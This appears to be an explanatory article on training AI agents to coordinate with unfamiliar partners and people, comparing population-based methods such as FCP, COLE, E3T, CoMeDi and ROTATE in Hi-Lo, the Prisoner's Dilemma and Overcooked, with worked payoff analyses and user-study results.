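The first four columns are averages. With its training partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent's average payoff was about 10 per cent lower when it prepared for the worst payoff, and about 4 per cent lower when it prepared for the worst regret. With new partners, the worst-case payoff method had the highest average, and the regret method averaged just over 1 per cent less than the best response.

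In cooking, both cautious agents did better on average than the ordinary agent, even with the training partners. Caution itself cannot explain this, because a true best response to an equal mix of partners has the highest possible average against that mix. The ordinary agent must have failed to learn that response. Villin and colleagues suggest that shifting the mix of partners worked like a curriculum and helped the cautious agents learn faster. Their results are a good reason to vary the mix during training, but they do not show that agents can be cautious without lowering their best possible average with the training partners.

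Caution can also undermine cooperation, as it did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The worst partner for the agent's payoff always defects, so the agent trained almost entirely against defectors and never learned how to treat a cooperator. It mostly defected, and its largest regret was 9 points. Two copies playing each other for three rounds would each lose the same amount by always defecting instead of always cooperating, getting 3 points instead of 12. A player who chose at random had a largest regret of only 5.5.

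Villin and colleagues prove that both methods keep some of their protection with new partners who behave much like the training partners. The guaranteed minimum falls as the partners become less similar, and the drop grows with the square of the number of rounds. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the formula guarantees only a payoff above −8.25, even though no player can get less than 0. The worst result with new partners was 3. There is no corresponding guarantee for the average, because the new partners could all resemble the worst training partner.

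### Caution for a team

A circumspect team reasoner can also prepare for the worst, and the result depends on what she is unsure about. Villin and colleagues do not consider this case, but it follows from the Hi-Lo payoffs. Suppose she knows that outsiders always choose Lo but knows nothing about ω. The Lo plan gives the pair 1 whatever ω is. An agent choosing alone can guarantee only 2/3, because it has to allow for a partner who chooses Hi. The team reasoner can rule out such a partner, because anyone who reasons as part of the team will also choose Lo. But two team reasoners who meet will get 1 when they could have had 2.

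If a team reasoner knows ω but has no idea what outsiders do, her most cautious plan is to choose Hi when ω is above one third and to randomise when it is below. In the worst case, outsiders always choose the opposite of the team's plan, so the Hi plan is worth 2ω and the Lo plan only ω. Choosing Hi with probability one third guarantees 2/3, which is more than 2ω when ω is below one third. When ω is 0.4, she should therefore choose Hi if she knows nothing about outsiders and fears the worst, but Lo if she is sure that they choose Lo.

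## Training against varied partners

HBA and circumspect team reasoning both need a description of possible partners before the agent can act. In reinforcement learning, the agent instead plays many games with a collection of partners and gradually adopts whatever behaviour raises its average payoff. The designer has to choose these partners but doesn't have to describe them.

Early agents trained only with copies of themselves or with other agents in training. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) tested such agents in a simple version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two players fill pots, fetch dishes and serve soup for a shared reward. The agents did very well with each other but much worse with a computer model of a human player. Most later work has therefore tried to train agents with more varied partners.

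### A population acts as a prior

Strouse, McKee and colleagues proposed Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), and researchers still use it as a baseline. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and kept three copies of each, from the start, middle and end of its training. They then trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96 copies, which no longer learned. Separate training runs can settle on different conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks meet. The earlier copies stand in for less skilled players.

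Let J(π, σ) be the expected team payoff when a policy π plays with a partner σ. The new agent looks for the π that maximizes the average J(π, σ) over the 96 partners, which is a best response to a belief that gives each partner a probability of 1/96. This prior is implicit in the make-up of the pool, and a third of it falls on partners that have learned nothing. If half the 32 runs happened to settle on one convention, the agent would face that convention in half its training games with fully trained partners, regardless of how common it is among people.

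Strouse and colleagues varied the make-up of the pool to test how much it matters. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game.

| Partner in the test | Fully trained partners only | With varied network designs | With earlier copies | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of a human player | 4.7 | 7.0 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| Untrained agents | 1.0 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

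A pool without beginners gives them a probability of zero, and the agent trained with it could hardly play with beginners. More surprisingly, the agent also did much worse with skilled partners.

*Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) uses the same method, training its agent with 16 self-play partners of varied style and skill, each equally likely to appear in any game.

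### Recognising a partner from memory

A trained agent can also learn to tell its partners apart. Suppose it plays five rounds of Hi-Lo, with payoffs of 2 and 1, against a pool of ten partners. Seven always choose Lo and three always choose Hi. Without memory, the agent does best by always choosing Lo, which earns 3.5 per game on average. An agent with memory can open with Lo and then repeat whatever its partner last chose. This earns 5.9, because the two players match in every round after the first. The agent makes the same choices as HBA would with a prior of 0.7 on the Lo type and 0.3 on the Hi type, but without listing types or calculating probabilities.

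Training against varied partners can even do better than HBA. In the earlier ten-round example, where the partner was either a copier or someone who always chose Lo, HBA never tried Hi because it held its beliefs fixed while looking ahead. An agent trained with four copiers and six partners who always chose Lo could learn to try Hi, because its score for the whole game would include the later benefit of finding a copier.

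Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, looked for this kind of inference inside trained networks. The agent played Overcooked with partners that differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve. It could choose which of the two jobs its partner did, but was not rewarded for modelling the partner. It did better with unfamiliar partners than both an agent without memory and an agent trained with only one partner. It also tended to give partners the job they were faster at.

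The researchers then tried to read the partner's speed from the network's memory. Their guesses were no better than chance at the start of a game but became more accurate as play went on. The guesses were much less accurate for agents that could not assign jobs and had less use for the information.

That could be a problem for an agent that needs to know whether its partner is a team reasoner. If the agent trains on Hi-Lo with outsiders who choose Hi one time in three, evidence of team reasoning makes no difference to its choice, so the training would give it no reason to remember that evidence. Remembering it would help the agent in a later Stag Hunt.

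Memory also doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to adapt. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested sequence models meant to adapt to a teammate from their interaction history, without further training. With unseen teammates, they often did worse than simple random baselines. Even an agent that can recognise its partner may do so too late. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested PACE, which rewards an agent for actions that help it identify its partner. PACE could not form a belief about its partner quickly enough, and scored about the same as a plain best response to the population.

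### Adding team reasoners to the training

Training only with fixed partners produces a best response to them, so it doesn't account for a partner who is also looking for the best joint plan. Circumspect team reasoning suggests a way to include such a partner. The objective below and its analysis follow from the definitions and are not published results, although some published methods have a similar form.

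Let the agent choose π to maximise

ω J(π, π) + (1 − ω) × (average of J(π, σ) over outsiders σ)

The partner follows the agent's own policy π with probability ω. In that case, any change to π changes what both players do, as when a team reasoner compares plans. Otherwise the partner is an outsider, whose policy does not depend on π. Setting ω to 1 gives self-play, and setting it to 0 gives training against fixed partners only, as in FCP.

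Take one round of Hi-Lo with outsiders who always choose Lo, and let x be the probability that π chooses Hi. The objective becomes

1 − (1 + ω)x + 3ωx²

This equals 1 if the agent always chooses Lo and 2ω if it always chooses Hi. No mixture does better than the better of the two, so the best policy switches from Lo to Hi at ω = 1/2. A team reasoner who is certain of her own membership, as a designed agent is, has the same threshold.

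Reinforcement learning can fail to find the best policy because it usually makes small changes in whatever direction raises the payoff. If the agent always chooses Lo, a small increase in x lowers the payoff, because an occasional Hi nearly always meets a Lo. Always choosing Lo is therefore a local maximum at every ω, even when ω is 1 and the partner is certain to be a copy. The agent moves towards Hi only if x starts above (1 + ω)/(6ω).

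The starting point matters even more if the designer freezes the copy while the agent learns and replaces it only occasionally. The agent then takes its copy's choice as given, as a benefactor does, and moves towards Hi only if x is above 1/(3ω).

| ω | Best policy | Agent moves towards Hi if x starts above | The same, with a frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Lo | 0.72 | never |
| 0.4 | Lo | 0.58 | 0.83 |
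| 0.6 | Hi | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | Hi | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 1 | Hi | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An agent that starts by choosing at random (x = 1/2) learns the right policy at every ω except 1/2 if both copies learn together. If the other copy is frozen and ω is 0.6, the agent ends up at Lo. An agent that first learns to play with Lo-playing outsiders and only then starts self-play also ends up at Lo, however large ω is. A designer who wants to combine self-play with training against outsiders should probably mix them from the start.

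Even a little self-play can change which policy is best. In the five-round game with ten partners, the trained agent opened with Lo and then copied its partner's last choice. If two of these agents meet, they choose Lo throughout and earn 5. Opening with Hi would lower the agent's average with the ten partners only from 5.9 to 5.8, and would earn 10 with a copy of itself. Hi is the better opening if copies make up more than about 2 per cent of the agent's partners. But training can miss this improvement too, because if one agent opens with Hi and the other with Lo, each then copies the other's last choice and they never match.

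A more basic limitation of the self-play term is that a copy shares the agent's arbitrary conventions as well as its way of reasoning. In the lever game, a copy will always pull the same ordinary lever as the agent, but a team reasoner from another laboratory may not. The weight ω is therefore the chance of meeting a copy, which may be much lower than the chance of meeting a team reasoner. Using other-play instead of self-play for the first term would help.

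### Published mixtures

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, arrived at a similar objective for a different reason. They noticed that an agent's average score with a population can rise while it becomes a worse partner for some members. Their method, COLE, adds the agent's score with itself to its average score with its earlier versions, giving more weight to the versions that cooperate badly. They tried training with 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the data from self-play, and preferred 25%.

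The agents trained with no self-play and those trained with a quarter self-play did best when paired with a model of a human player. Which of the two did better depended on the kitchen. The difference was clearer with skilled AI partners trained by four other methods. The table gives average points in one-minute games, where a soup is worth 20.

| Kitchen | No self-play | One quarter self-play |
|---|---|---|
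| Cramped Room | 170 | 213 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 183 | 179 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 166 |
| Forced Coordination | 46 | 86 |
| Counter Circuit | 91 | 106 |

In one recorded game, the agent trained without self-play and its partner blocked each other for about 11 seconds because the agent would not let the partner bring a plate to the pot. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent learns less when it trains only with partners who play badly. If so, self-play helped mainly by teaching the agent to cook well. That is a good reason to include self-play, but it does not mean that the agent learned to expect a team reasoner.

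In *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Yan, Guo and colleagues present E3T, which trains an agent without a population of partners. The agent's partner is a copy of itself that acts at random with probability ε at each step. In one round of Hi-Lo, this is the mixed objective with ω = 1 − ε and outsiders who choose Hi half the time. Choosing Hi is then the best policy for every ε, and always choosing Lo is no longer a local maximum if ε is above 0.8.

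The resemblance weakens in longer games, where a partner who sometimes slips is different from one who consistently does something else. An E3T agent trains only with the first kind. Still, E3T averaged 114 points with models of human players, compared with 90 for the best population method tested and 66 for self-play, and it trained in 1.9 hours, compared with 17.9 for that population method. In a three-player football game, self-play teams scored in 79 per cent of attacks during training but in only 7 per cent when the researchers combined players from separate runs. With random actions mixed in, the figures were 76 and 49 per cent.

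E3T also includes a network that predicts the partner's next action from the partner's previous five, so the Overcooked scores cannot be attributed to the randomness alone. The football experiment used only the random mixture.

In one kitchen, the best ε was 0.3 with AI partners and 0.5 with the human model, perhaps because the human model often stood still. The researchers set ε to zero in Forced Coordination, where neither player can make a soup alone.

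### Making the partners differ

FCP relies on chance for its variety, because separate training runs may or may not settle on different conventions. Other methods reward the population for being diverse. TrajeDi encourages members of the population to produce different courses of play. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduces MEP, which rewards the population when its members' average policy is spread over many actions. The final agent then trains more often with the partners it coordinates with poorly.

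Good training partners need more than variety. For example, a Hi-Lo population in which half the members always choose Hi and half always choose Lo has the same average policy as one in which every member tosses a coin, so MEP gives both the same diversity bonus. But members of the first population score 1.5 on average when paired with copies of themselves, while the coin-tossers score only 0.75. MEP therefore also needs its self-play reward, which favours the first population.

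LIPO, BRDiv and CoMeDi instead look for incompatible conventions by training each policy to do well with its own partner and badly with other policies' partners. If one Hi-Lo policy always chooses Hi, the best second policy under this objective always chooses Lo, which earns 1 with its own partner and nothing with the first policy.

Over a longer game, however, a policy can meet this goal without learning a useful convention. It can open with an arbitrary signal, cooperate if its partner returns the signal, and otherwise ruin the game. Researchers call this sabotage and have seen it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, where policies deliberately play unplayable cards. An agent learns little from training with such a partner, because nothing the agent tries works.

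CoMeDi discourages sabotage through "mixed play". A policy may start a game with someone else's partner and finish it with its own, so ruining the game at the start would lower its own score. *ROTATE* takes a related approach, alternating between training the agent and generating a new partner that exposes a weakness in the agent, measured by regret. The new partner must also be able to do well with some other agent when starting from situations that arise in training.

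A partner can be competent at the start of a game and useless later. *ROTATE* gives the example of a robot chef that cooks well but stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. An ideal partner keeps away and never triggers the stop. An agent that comes too close cannot undo it, so it learns nothing about how to cooperate after the chef has stopped.

The researchers tested this in a five-round game where matching on either of two actions gave a reward of 1, and a third, harmful action gave −1 and ended the game. When partners were not required to stay competent, the last one generated was almost certain to choose the harmful action in over a third of the 341 possible situations. With the requirement, that probability was close to zero in every situation.

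ROTATE was tested on six tasks, level-based foraging and five Overcooked kitchens, and had the highest average score on five of them. The test partners came from several sources, including self-play, BRDiv and hand-written programs. CoMeDi was the strongest competing method overall. FCP did particularly well with partners that resembled its own training pool, so a test with only such partners would have overstated its general performance. ROTATE did best with a moderate requirement that training partners be competent, since very cooperative partners gave the agent too little practice with difficult ones.

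Other recent methods aim to make challenging partners more plausible. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) first trains a model to generate many kinds of cooperative partner. A second learner, the adversary, then searches that model for partners with whom the agent does badly. Because the adversary can choose only partners that the model can generate, it is less likely to produce saboteurs.

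*PopGen* (2026) looks for partners with different goals. This matters in its Overcooked tests, which use four partners. Two load the pot but don't serve soup, and only one of these starts the cooking. The other two serve soup but never fetch an onion. The table compares average counts per game for the method's agent, PopPlay, and a self-play agent.

| Partner | Onions PopPlay adds | Soups PopPlay serves | Onions self-play agent adds | Soups self-play agent serves |
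|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills pot and starts it | 0.23 | 8.14 | 0 | 5.55 |
| Only fills pot | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Fetches dishes and serves | 5.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits and serves | 5.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PopPlay took over whichever job its partner left undone, but it still managed less than one soup per game with the partner who only filled the pot, so it was far from fully adaptable. The self-play agent only tried to serve, so with either serving partner nobody put an onion in the pot. With the partner who only filled the pot, the self-play agent fetched a dish 22 times per game but never started the soup. The FCP and MEP agents also kept to serving.

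Designers can also vary the environment. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained agents by self-play alone in many different environments. The agents learned to cooperate with new partners, including people, in environments they had not seen. A convention that depends on one kitchen's layout is useless in the next, so the agents probably had to learn more general habits. This is good evidence against the view that self-play always produces brittle partners.

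The two kinds of variety can also be combined. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trained an agent with a population of these cross-environment agents, which still differed from each other. For example, agents from different training runs might act differently when holding an onion below a pot. The new agent did better than existing methods in the five standard Overcooked kitchens, both when paired with agents from separate runs and when paired with models of human players.

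### Results with people

Strouse and colleagues ran the first large test of population training with people. They recruited 114 people online, each of whom played 20 one-minute games of Overcooked with different agents. Teams with FCP delivered significantly more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model of human play. Participants also preferred FCP to each of the others. As in the tests with AI partners, teams did significantly worse when the FCP agent's training had left out the earlier copies.

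People's movements help explain the result. Human players often stood still. The FCP agent had seen beginners do this in training, but self-play agents had not. FCP also used the two cooking pots about as evenly as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one. One participant said some partners seemed to know they had to move around him or her, while others got stuck.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) set a higher standard in its user study of CoMeDi by comparing agents with an expert human partner. Teams with the expert averaged 3.25. Only CoMeDi did better, and the difference just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). The researchers also found that people followed several conventions, and that the one learned by pure self-play worked well in only half the situations where the choice of convention mattered.

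In the same year, Li and colleagues had 130 students, 70 of whom had never played Overcooked, play with COLE and one other agent in five kitchens. On a scale where 1 means a complete preference for COLE and 0.5 means no preference, students rated it at 0.88 against self-play, 0.85 against FCP, 0.70 against another population method and 0.68 against MEP. The researchers had excluded 18 people, some for incomplete answers and some for giving the agents zero on everything. Excluding people for all-zero ratings is worrying in a study of preferences, because some of them may simply have disliked the agents.

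Yan and colleagues also report that E3T worked better with people than earlier methods did. They tested E3T and MEP with 20 people over 600 rounds but took the scores for the other methods from previous studies, so the comparison with MEP is more reliable than the others.

Those results are several years old, and newer agents do better. In live play with new human partners, the 2025 agent that trained with an adversary searching a generative model did significantly better than five earlier methods. But FCP, MEP and E3T are still often used for comparison. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) compares its agent with MEP and E3T, and *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) adapts FCP and E3T to kitchens where the agent sees only part of what is happening.

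Methods are hard to rank across studies that use different test partners, human players and amounts of training. *JaxAHT* (2026) should help by providing common code, a shared set of test teammates and records of people playing. It also makes the comparison fairer by tuning each method separately and limiting its computing time. In most of these studies, though, people played one kind of game for a few minutes, and they all had the same goal of serving soup.

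### Varied but unrealistic

People may also want something that the score leaves out. In a version of Overcooked with both onion and tomato soup, tomato soup takes more moves, so self-play agents learn to make only onion soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an FCP agent trained with a pool of such agents and then paired with a person who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. The agent spoils the soup by adding onions. Its training partners may have used different routes and pots, but none made tomato soup, so this partner had zero probability under its prior. More training runs would not have helped, because they would all have rewarded onion soup.

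The researchers therefore recommend including partners with other preferences in training, even when those preferences lower the score. Their advice also matters for U. If the person values tomato soup, a team payoff that counts only soups served is probably wrong, and a circumspect team reasoner who maximised it would spoil the soup too.

Training with a model of human play requires data from real people, which are expensive to collect, and a model built from too little data can be poor. In the experiment by Strouse and colleagues, FCP did better with people than an agent trained with such a model. The researchers had recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half the data to build the model. FCP did better even when the partner was a second human model, built from the other half. This is good evidence that a varied but artificial pool can be more useful than one narrow imitation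 of people. Realism may still matter, because an accurate set of human models might have done even better.

Later work tries to combine the two. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a generative model on simulated partners and then adjusts it with a small amount of human data. The result is still a prior, but the human data can shift it towards how people behave.

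### Partners who respond

Most training partners also form no beliefs about the agent. *ROTATE* assumes that its generated teammates choose their actions from the current state alone, although the agent can remember the whole game. FCP's partners do not learn while the agent trains. They may react to where it is standing, but they do not change their conventions to suit it. An agent that trains only with such partners learns to follow them. Strouse and colleagues intended this because they wanted their agent to follow a person's lead.

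Following can fail when the partner is also trying to follow, as with the two agents that opened with Lo and then copied each other. A team reasoner would allow for this, because a plan in which both players wait for each other is usually a bad one.

People may also be better at adapting than frozen partners are. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, students rated COLE slightly below MEP and scored slightly less with it. MEP always went round the kitchen anticlockwise. This made it an accidental leader, and people soon learned to fit in with it. COLE varied its route to suit the situation, which sometimes led to collisions. A fixed habit that would make an agent a poor partner for another inflexible agent can make it a good partner for a person, who can rely on it.

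An agent can learn about responsive partners if some of its training partners are learning too. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed policies. Each fixed policy was defined by its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents did not know which kind of opponent they faced and had to infer it from the opponent's choices.

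These agents learned to cooperate, but they learned to defect when the researchers removed the fixed policies or told them who their opponents were. Weis and colleagues explain the result in several steps, which they tested separately. An agent trained with varied fixed policies learned to recognise its opponent and adapt during the game. A new agent trained against this adaptable one learned to exploit it by steering it into cooperating while taking a larger share of the reward. When two such exploiters trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

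This training has the same structure as the mixed objective, with about equal weight on learners and fixed partners. But each agent maximised its own payoff, so it cooperated because of what it could make its opponent do, not because it had compared joint plans. It could stop cooperating if it met an opponent it could safely exploit. A team reasoner, who cares about the pair's payoff, would not be tempted to do this as long as U was higher when both cooperated. The experiment still supports including partners that react to the agent, since the agents might never have learned to cooperate from fixed policies alone.

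Language models can also serve as responsive partners. They can adapt to a conversation without further training, much as Weis and colleagues' agents adapt during a game, and Weis and colleagues expect varied training partners to help these models cooperate too. A language model can also help an agent recognise its partner. In *ReCollab*, the agent adapted better across kitchens when its language model could compare the partner's play with stored examples of known types.

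*The Collaboration Gap* treats the language models themselves as the unfamiliar teammates. Earlier research on ad hoc teamwork usually gave agents no way to talk, or only a few fixed messages, whereas these models can discuss the task freely and agree on a plan. Such an agreement would be enough to solve Hi-Lo, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma an agent would still have to judge whether its partner meant what it said.
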